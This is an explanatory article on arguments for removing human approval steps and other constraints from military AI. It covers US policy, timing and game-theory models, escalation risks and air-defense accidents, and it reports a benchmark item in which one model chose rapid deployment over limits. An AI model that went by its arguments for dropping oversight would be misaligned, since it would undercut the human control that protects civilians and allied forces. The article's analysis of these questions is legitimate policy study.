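# Battlefield pressure to strip behavioral constraints from military AI

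## What the constraints are and why speed is said to count against them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations, steer drones and shoot down incoming missiles. Much of this software works under behavioral constraints, which are limits that an AI system or its users keep even when breaking them would advance the mission. For example, a drone may have to wait for a person to approve each shot, or a language model may decline to help plan a strike. Some officials and strategists argue that these limits have become a liability because combat now moves faster than people can apply them.

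Their case, the speed argument, rests on four premises:

1. Constraints take time.
2. Time decides engagements.
3. Rivals will drop their constraints.
4. The side that loses for this reason cannot recover.

If all four premises hold, the side without constraints wins, and a government that waits to see what its rivals do will act too late. The argument needs all four. If a check takes two seconds when thirty are available, the first premise is true but the delay doesn't matter. If rivals keep their own checks, they gain no speed advantage. The argument also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that a system without checks still hits the right targets, since a force gains nothing by firing first if it destroys its own aircraft.

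The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, made this argument in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behavior matches what its makers or users intend.

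The speed in the passage is mainly the speed of adoption, though people often read it as a statement about combat. Hegseth asked for measures of "cycle time" and adoption rates, and for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must go. None of this concerns the time between sighting a target and firing, so a force could install a new model every month and still have a person approve every shot. Faster adoption can still affect combat, because testing is how a military learns whether a system stays within its limits under pressure. A force that hurries testing to field a system sooner knows less about how that system will behave in a fight.

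An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national-security outlet, states the combat version more plainly. It uses the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The author argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but while a person does the deciding, "the cycle runs at human speed". A rival that lets the machine decide would run its own cycle orders of magnitude faster. Against such a rival, the author argues, full human control guarantees that "we lose before we can control anything", a claim that combines the second and fourth premises. The author hedges the third, writing only that adversaries may not accept the same limit. The author also applies the argument only to a narrow class of decisions, and recommends keeping people in charge of planning, logistics and most intelligence analysis.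 The article concedes that for most of the autonomous capabilities militaries are fielding or considering, nobody yet has the evidence that would justify trusting them.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, state the fourth premise most boldly. In *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, they compare the first country to build command software for autonomous forces with the first to build a nuclear weapon, which they say held the strategic advantage for a generation. The comparison is shaky, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Bondar and Mande are also inconsistent about the third premise. They write in one passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone or other platform, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

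### Four kinds of constraint

"Constraint" covers several things that work differently. To tell them apart, suppose a reconnaissance drone finds an enemy rocket launcher parked beside an occupied apartment block. The launcher's crew will probably drive off within three minutes. A decision-support system, software that proposes targets or plans but leaves the decision to people, recommends a strike.

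A human approval step, often called a "human in the loop", requires an officer to review the video and approve the strike before anything fires. A forty-second review only delays the strike by forty seconds, but if the officer has a dozen other proposals waiting, a target such as a mobile launcher may be gone before the officer gets to it.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. Here they might require a brigade commander to approve any strike near housing. If the commander takes five minutes to reach, the chance to strike is lost. But the rules can also save time by settling much of the question in advance, as when an order from the night before permits fire on any launcher that has just fired.

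Refusal is a trained tendency of an AI model to decline certain requests. Suppose the staff ask a commercial language model to match a munition to the launcher, and the model declines. Someone then rewords the request or does the work by hand, and the available time runs out. This part of the example is more speculative than the rest. In the January memorandum, Hegseth complained of "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered that contracts include "any lawful use" language, but he cited no operation that a refusal had delayed. A usage policy also differs from a refusal, because it is a developer's contractual rule and binds the customer even if the model would comply.

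Legal duty comes from the law of armed conflict, the international law that limits how war is fought. An attacker must take feasible precautions to verify the target and spare civilians, which can take time, and must hold fire if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the expected deaths among the block's residents would be excessive in relation to the value of destroying one launcher, the strike is unlawful no matter how quickly the officer decides. The lawful course is to wait until the launcher is on an open road, or to let it go.

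The first premise therefore fits the approval step well and the other constraints less well. Rules of engagement can take time or save it, depending on who wrote them and when. The proportionality rule limits what a force may do, however fast its computers are. At least on paper, US officials have not used the speed argument against the law. Hegseth asked for models without limits on *lawful* uses, and his new board cannot waive a statute.

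The approval step is also the easiest constraint to remove, because it often exists only in policy. Noah Tan gives an example in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). US company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on every engagement. A military could remove that requirement by changing its procedures and perhaps a setting, without modifying the aircraft.

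### Reaction time, volume and jammed links

Advocates of looser constraints often lump together at least three pressures as "machine speed," though they call for different remedies.

Reaction time is the interval between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response still helps. When that interval is too short for a person to understand the situation and respond, an approval step cannot work. The usual substitute is human supervision, or "human on the loop", where the system acts on its own but a person can stop it. The speed argument is most accurate about reaction time, and missile defense is the standard example.

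An article in The Cipher Brief presents cyber operations as the clearest example of speed counting against constraints. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. By its count, that time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026, and it is projected to reach an hour later in 2026. Even an hour is ample time for an engineer to approve one patch. At that pace, an approval step becomes unworkable only when hundreds of flaws arrive together, which is a problem of volume rather than speed.

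Volume is the number of decisions each reviewer receives. Bondar and Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, occupies three to six people: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the payload, and a commander who makes the engagement call. They conclude that only software can reduce this demand for people. Their list suggests a narrower conclusion, because only the commander approves the strike. Software that flies the aircraft and watches the feeds would release most of the crew and leave the decision to fire with the commander.

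As decisions multiply, human approval tends to become less meaningful before anyone abolishes it. The article in The Cipher Brief describes a reviewer who receives a list of targets that an AI system has drawn from signals, imagery and records of people's movements. The reviewer cannot go back through all that material and can only check whether the targets look roughly right. This catches some gross errors but cannot verify the reasoning. The author compares this to Microsoft's use of US-based "digital escorts", who entered changes made by engineers in China into government cloud systems, often without understanding the changes. Under enough pressure, the author argues, such review becomes a rubber stamp that adds delay but no safety. The article proposes either slowing the system or narrowing its scope until people can properly review its decisions, or admitting that the decision is autonomous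 and designing the controls accordingly.

Jamming is a separate problem, because an operator with more time still can't send an approval over a dead radio link. Bondar and Mande call the link between drone and operator "the tether". Most drones need it to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts it, they fall or drift off course. This is a strong argument for more autonomy in flight and navigation, but a weaker one for letting the machine choose what to hit, because an operator can often choose before the link fails. Just Security gives two examples. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target), could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final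 target groups on their screens, and AI on the drones could adjust their flight if the signal dropped.

The hard case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has found a target. It can abandon the mission, or it can search for a target and choose one by itself, as Russia's V2U reportedly can. The real drawback of requiring a human to choose the target here is abandoned missions, more than delay.

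### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people regularly claim in public debate that it does both. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A longer analysis in Breaking Defense similarly concluded that the rewrite added a flowchart, a working group and paragraphs of ethical principles, but no major new limits.

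The definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may do many other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking those the operator has selected, timing the shot and homing in. A specific target group has to be a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

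| Category | What the weapon does after activation | Illustration | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only what an operator has selected | Altius, as its maker says crews use it | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages; an operator can intervene | Altius, as its maker has marketed it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and engages; no operator needs to be able to intervene | Israel's Harpy, which hunts radar emitters | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |

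The central requirement, which applies to every category, is that designers build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The glossary does not define that phrase. In a 2016 statement that Tan cites in Just Security, US diplomats at the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. Before development begins, reviewers check for such judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon, so a commander can exercise it hours ahead by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. This flexibility lets the policy cover both missile interceptors and bombers, but it also gives critics very little basis for showing that human judgment has become minimal.

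Senior review is the firmest constraint. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it the first time, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed a legal review, that tests or test plans reflect an enemy who fights back, that operators can understand the controls, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone behind enemy jamming cannot reach its operator, so it must break off.

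All of this takes months of office work but doesn't slow the system down in battle. The January memorandum's case for speed therefore applies to the review, while the argument about speed in combat hardly applies to it.

The directive already makes exceptions where combat speed matters most. Supervised autonomous weapons need no senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", a phrase that treats reaction time and the volume of an attack as separate problems. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both exemptions require an operator who can intervene, and they apply only to weapons that select and engage materiel, meaning equipment and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming,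 against materiel. For anything else, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive has never applied to cyber capabilities, the domain in which The Cipher Brief finds the speed argument easiest to make.

The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission, and it expressly rejects the reading that never firing carries the lowest risk. Users must still follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement, whether or not an exemption applies.

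Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these rules have slowed anything. Tan writes that, on a natural reading of the policy, the United States does not currently authorize the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no public report contradicts that. But the policy includes an approval process, and the department has never stated that no weapon has passed through it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered a congressional watchdog's finding that the Pentagon is building AI weapons and other projects that, by officials' own account, do not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. Anyone who blames those guidelines for delaying a program would first have to show that the program followed them.

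### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with yearly reviews after that. News searches found no published revision. The department may have issued one without publicity, and some of the new policy may be in a classified annex due on the same schedule. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide.

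The order requires the update to secure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit a general policy that AI be reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor with a stop button would meet that definition, so the order neither requires an approval step nor rules one out. It also contains no instruction on the phrase about human judgment.

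Targeting doctrine, a separate set of documents on how the military chooses what to strike, has reportedly already changed. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the department approved a new version in April 2026 that allows AI a larger role in designating targets. A Chinese-language item from Russian state media, Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), reports that people initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine allows for a later shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, and that the pace of future war and rivals' progress may require full autonomy. If this is accurate, an official US text now contains the speed argument as applied to combat, which the January memorandum does not. However, a second-hand account from a Russian state outlet is weak evidence for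 such a specific claim.

Outside the government, the argument over the revision is about definitions. Bondar and Mande want "autonomous weapon system" to cover any munition or software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including a program that directs a whole force of drones. They favor faster adoption, but their definition would bring more software under senior review at a time when Hegseth wants fewer hurdles.

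Tan would keep the existing categories but define them more precisely. He imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation that a person selected no longer exists, and Tan doubts that the original approval still covers searching for its tanks one by one. The problem is clearer under the glossary, which does not count a type of tank as a specific target group. A swarm built to fall back on attacking any tank of the right model is therefore arguably an autonomous weapon, and should have gone to senior review before formal development began.

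## What timing arithmetic and race models show

Simple arithmetic can test the first two premises of the speed argument, that constraints take time and that time decides engagements. The other two concern what rivals will do and whether the slower side can recover. Theorists study these questions with games and race models, which are more speculative.

### A missile over the horizon

Missiles that skim the sea are a hard case for an approval step, because the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives a formula for the distance at which a ship's radar can first see one:

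R = 4.124 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

R is in kilometers, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. As RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* explains, such formulas use an Earth radius a third larger than the real one to allow for the atmosphere's effect on radar waves. With the radar at 20 meters and the missile at 5 meters, R is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes about 31 seconds.

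The crew cannot spend all of that time on approval. The radar has to form a track, and the interceptor has to fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance. Suppose that detection and launch preparation take 5 seconds, that interceptors average 1,000 meters per second, and that they cannot hit anything closer than 1.5 km. The crew watches the result of each shot and needs 10 seconds before firing again. The minimum range and the 10-second pause come from Smith's thesis, and the other figures are round numbers. If an officer approves the engagement once, before the first launch, the ship gets this many shots:

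| Time taken by approval | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 0 |

A 20-second approval still leaves the ship four shots against the slower missile, because the time it takes up was too short for a fifth. A 10-second approval halves the ship's shots against the faster missile, from two to one. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of a kill, the missile's chance of getting through rises from 9% to 30%. Smith's comparison of real missiles also shows that higher speed leaves fewer chances to intercept. A destroyer's defenses get six chances against the Sardine, which flies at Mach 0.9, and three against a version of the Sizzler that flies at Mach 2.5 and has a similar range.

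Approval takes up only part of this time, and engineers can save seconds elsewhere. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) described radar upgrades that would cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. Raising the radar helps far more. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters, the formula gives a horizon of about 235 km, which leaves 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than 4 against the faster, provided the radar is powerful enough to detect them. A navy that is short of 10 seconds can therefore gain them by raising its radar instead of dropping the approval step.

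A military can also make the decision earlier. Ousborne wanted operators to manage their weapons through "preestablished doctrine" because they could not react to each threat in real time. In an automatic engagement mode, for example, a defensive system fires at threats that match preset criteria unless a person stops it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues for this approach more broadly, proposing that a relationship of command replace direct human control inside the decision cycle. The drawback is that commanders set the criteria without knowing about later events, such as an airliner straying off course.

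### Twenty targets in a minute

Too many targets at once can overwhelm an approval step even when each decision is quick. An operator who needs 10 seconds per approval can review 6 targets a minute. If 20 missiles appear within a minute, 14 are still unreviewed at the end. Attackers can arrange this. Ousborne reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were advertising anti-ship missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive almost simultaneously.

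A defender with four operators could clear 24 targets a minute if they divided the work cleanly. Alternatively, one operator could approve the whole raid as a group, at the risk of failing to notice a friendly aircraft among the missiles. The same number of targets is much easier to handle when they are slow. Twenty propeller drones flying at 50 meters per second, first seen at 28 km, would take about nine minutes to arrive, and a single operator could review them all in under three and a half minutes.

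The operator may not be the bottleneck. Ousborne noted that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships had few fire-control channels, the equipment that guides interceptors to their targets. A ship that can guide only three interceptors at once cannot engage 20 missiles simultaneously, even if no one has to approve the shots.

### When an approval step is worth keeping

A reviewer costs time but also prevents mistakes, so a military has to weigh the two. A simple rule is to keep the approval step if:

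(1 − h) × e × c × C > h × (d + v) × L

- h is the chance that a track (an object the sensors are following) is hostile.
- e is the chance that the system would fire on a track that is not hostile.
- c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- C is the cost of one such error.
- d is the added chance that a hostile gets through because of the delay.
- v is the chance that the reviewer wrongly vetoes a shot at a hostile.
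- L is the loss when a hostile gets through.

The left side is the expected harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the expected harm the reviewer causes. With illustrative values of e = 0.02, c = 0.5, d + v = 0.05 and C = L, the condition becomes 0.01 × (1 − h) > 0.05 × h, which holds when h is below about 0.17. With these values, the crew should keep the review step on a patrol where one track in twenty is hostile, but drop it in a raid where most tracks are hostile.

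The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. In the missile example, a 10-second approval step doesn't change the slower missile's chance of getting through, but it raises the faster one's by 21 percentage points. If v is 0.02, the step is worth keeping up to an h of 0.33 against the slower missile but only 0.04 against the faster. The relative harm of each kind of error matters just as much. If shooting down an airliner or an allied bomber is ten times as bad as taking a hit, the original break-even point rises from 0.17 to 0.67. If reviewers start approving without checking, c falls toward zero. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors, while accidents with real air-defense systems give some idea of e.

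Under the rule, switching between modes is better than choosing one permanently. A ship can require approval on an ordinary day and turn on automatic engagement when it detects a salvo. The decision to switch is the weak point, because the crew must estimate h from the same sensors that may be giving the system false readings. The rule also weighs only harms and benefits, while the legal duty to take feasible precautions applies whichever side of the inequality is larger.

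### Two games between rivals

The break-even rule treats the enemy's behavior as fixed, but in the speed argument each side must respond to the other. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to keep or drop their approval steps, and score the outcome as zero if both keep them. A side that drops them alone gains G from being faster but loses F from its own systems' extra errors, including fratricide. Its slower rival loses B. If both drop them, neither is faster, and each loses F plus X, where X reflects the risk that two automated forces escalate by accident. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that this kind of escalation requires autonomous weapons on both sides, so X applies only when both sides automate.

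With G = 3, F = 1, X = 1 and B = 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is our side's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| We keep | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| We drop | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

Each side scores higher by dropping its checks, whatever its rival does. Both sides therefore drop their checks and end up worse off than if both had kept them.

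If unchecked systems make worse mistakes and bring a smaller advantage (F = 2 and G = 1), the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| We keep | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| We drop | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Here each side does best by matching its rival, whether that means keeping the checks or dropping them. Both outcomes are stable. Two sides that would prefer restraint can still end up without it because each fears that the other is about to drop its checks.

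In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of being faster than a constrained rival (G) is greater than the harm from the errors that speed brings (F), while in the stag hunt it is smaller. Both games also require the harm of facing a faster enemy (B) to exceed F plus the risk of accidental escalation (X). Otherwise, a side does better to keep its checks even against a rival that has none, and the speed argument fails.

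A remark by Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, fits the stag hunt better. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where things happen faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But Work added that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best reply would be the same whatever the competitor chose. If Work's reasoning is typical, whether states keep their constraints depends heavily on whether rivals really are dropping theirs.

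The two games also call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, each side needs good evidence that the other is keeping its checks. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence makes cheating more tempting, so the sides also need a way to detect and punish cheating. Because both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual abandonment, the prisoner's dilemma is as much a reason to want an enforceable agreement as it is to drop constraints, the purpose for which people sometimes cite it.

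*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, includes a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons. A defense minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while a rival makes the same choice. If both accept limits, they stay roughly equal. If only one accelerates, it gains a decisive edge in the air, and if both do, they enter a dangerous arms race. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. These answers can't show which choice is wiser in reality, because the scenario assumes the decisive edge that critics of the speed argument dispute.

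The tables above have the same limitation, since they show what follows from a set of payoffs but not what the payoffs are. They also treat constraints as all or nothing, although a navy could automate its missile defenses and still require approval for every strike on land. G may well exceed F for a ship facing supersonic missiles but be less than F for a strike on a launcher beside an apartment block.

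### Racing by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to each of the other teams, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

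Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to letting an equally safe rival win, is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also adds a risk of ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because the team might have won anyway and now has a more dangerous AI. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the risk balance, which happens when:

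safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

In the most surprising result, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the two teams at full enmity learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows, so close races are the most dangerous.

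The model fits the hurried testing of a new system better than it fits a decision to fire. It also assumes the point that matters most here, since it subtracts safety from capability, so that a less careful team always scores higher. In battle, carelessness can lower a force's score, as when its drones attack its own vehicles. Altmann and Sauer similarly write that the danger of fratricide too fast for anyone to stop gives militaries a reason to keep people in the decision. The model also assumes that the first to finish wins everything, which is the strongest form of the speed argument's fourth premise. That assumption suits a race to a single invention better than a war in which both sides keep adapting.

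The article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in the model learn about capability and always predict each other's safety choices correctly. Real militaries have to guess at both. The model therefore leaves out the danger of falsely believing that a rival has dropped its checks, which better information about the rival's safety practices could reduce.

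### Accidental escalation between automated forces

Altmann and Sauer describe how the loss called X above could arise. Two hostile states are in a crisis, and each has a swarm of autonomous weapons close to the other's. A swarm that waits for confirmation of an attack may be destroyed first, so each side programs its swarm to react within a split second. Then one swarm misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, or detects a sudden move by the other swarm, and evades or fires. The second swarm responds, and fighting begins before anyone on either side has made a decision. Neither military could have tested for this, since it cannot run its software against the enemy's.

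Automated systems have already triggered each other in civilian life. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive US share prices down sharply, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that a stock exchange has an authority that can impose circuit breakers on everyone, whereas rival states have no such authority above them. During the Cold War, people had between ten minutes and several hours to check false alarms of nuclear attack, and they used that time to conclude that the alarms were false.

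This mechanism is plausible, but Altmann and Sauer had no case of it in combat, and the comparison with markets is loose. Trading programs interact constantly by design, while commanders can keep swarms apart or program them to retreat when a situation is unclear. The scenario is most convincing where a swarm that delays will be lost, so it depends on the same time pressure as the speed argument. Altmann and Sauer add that cheap, uncrewed swarms would also make deliberate surprise attacks more attractive, because the swarms are hard to defend against and don't risk the lives of the attacker's soldiers.

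Political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later presented the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, examined these dangers in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, says he asked how two features of autonomous weapons, faster operation and less human control, could affect arms races, crises and wartime escalation. *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of his views, says fighting at machine speed can help a country win a conflict faster but can also make it lose faster.

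Fear of a fast defeat can itself be dangerous. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a nuclear state might worry about losing a conventional war before its leaders could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch nuclear weapons as soon as it detects an attack, or authorize lower commanders in advance to fire them. In that case, removing human checks from conventional weapons would leave people less time to decide about nuclear ones.

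Horowitz also gives the opposing case. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the outcome to depend largely on how confident states are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, since confident states have less reason to take risks with automation. He says the evidence to settle the matter does not yet exist.

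### An interest in the adversary's restraint

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each nation to insist that its *adversaries* keep human control of their military systems. Nations would do this even without trusting the people on the other side, because fully autonomous systems that pursue military objectives without human compassion would be more dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, a case in which the United States benefited from human control on the Soviet side.

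Both tables support the claim about interests, since our side always scores higher when the rival keeps its checks. But the speed argument also implies this, because any side would rather face a slower enemy. Each side's interest in the other's restraint can lead to an agreement only if both will accept limits themselves, and each will want to know that the other is complying.

That is hard to verify. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside, and that the difference may be a single checkbox in the software, which a military could change back minutes after an inspection. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the problem and compare it to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They add that critics of arms control worry that transparency exposes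 weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

More modest measures would suit a stag hunt, where states mainly need reassurance. Horowitz proposes that militaries share information about their deployment of machine-learning systems under an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Altmann and Sauer favor a full ban on autonomous weapons and suggest enforcing it with "glass boxes", secure recorders that store the data passing between a weapon and its operators. After a suspected violation, a state would hand the encrypted records to an international monitoring body. Such recorders could deter a government that expects to face the same rivals for years, but would do little to deter one that expects to win the war before anyone reads the records.

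## The record of automatic air and missile defense

Air defense is the longest-running case of militaries giving up a human approval step to gain speed. In an April 2026 policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, called autonomy in weapons "a half-century-old reality" and pointed out that the public debate treats it as a future problem. Investigators have examined the worst accidents in detail, and their findings give some idea of how often a system picks the wrong target and how often a person catches the mistake. The break-even rule relied on assumed values for both.

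### How the systems decide to fire

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects its own ship from missiles that get past the ship's other defenses. Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar, displays and missiles. Patriot is a truck-mounted US Army system that shoots at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Israel's Iron Dome shoots at short-range rockets, except those it calculates will land on open ground.

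All four follow similar steps. A radar detects an object, and software joins successive readings into a track. The software classifies the track by its speed, height and path, then compares it with criteria that people set beforehand. Patriot and Aegis can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may only mean that the transponder is broken.

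*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with air defense as an Army engineering psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic engagement mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a crew in which one officer identifies tracks and decides on engagements while an assistant fires. Their screen shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red, so the computer has already classified each track before the officer judges it.

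Militaries limit automatic fire by place, time, type of target and the power to switch modes. Phalanx is tightly limited. It reaches only about a mile from the ship, it fires at objects whose speed and course make them look like incoming missiles, and the crew can keep it switched off until they expect an attack. Patriot reaches much farther, into airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s antimissile system that the Army built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be at that altitude, and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates lower down, where tracks are ambiguous, and its automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence the engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told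 crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to run each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came to trust the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers. Over the following years the Army trained its crews less and staffed them with less experienced people.

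### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch himself, so the system did not fire automatically.

The ship's radar had tracked the aircraft correctly. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the usual air corridor, but the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). The leaked findings blamed the crew rather than the equipment (Time, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*). Crowe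 later listed the crew's errors, including the belief that the airliner was descending (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

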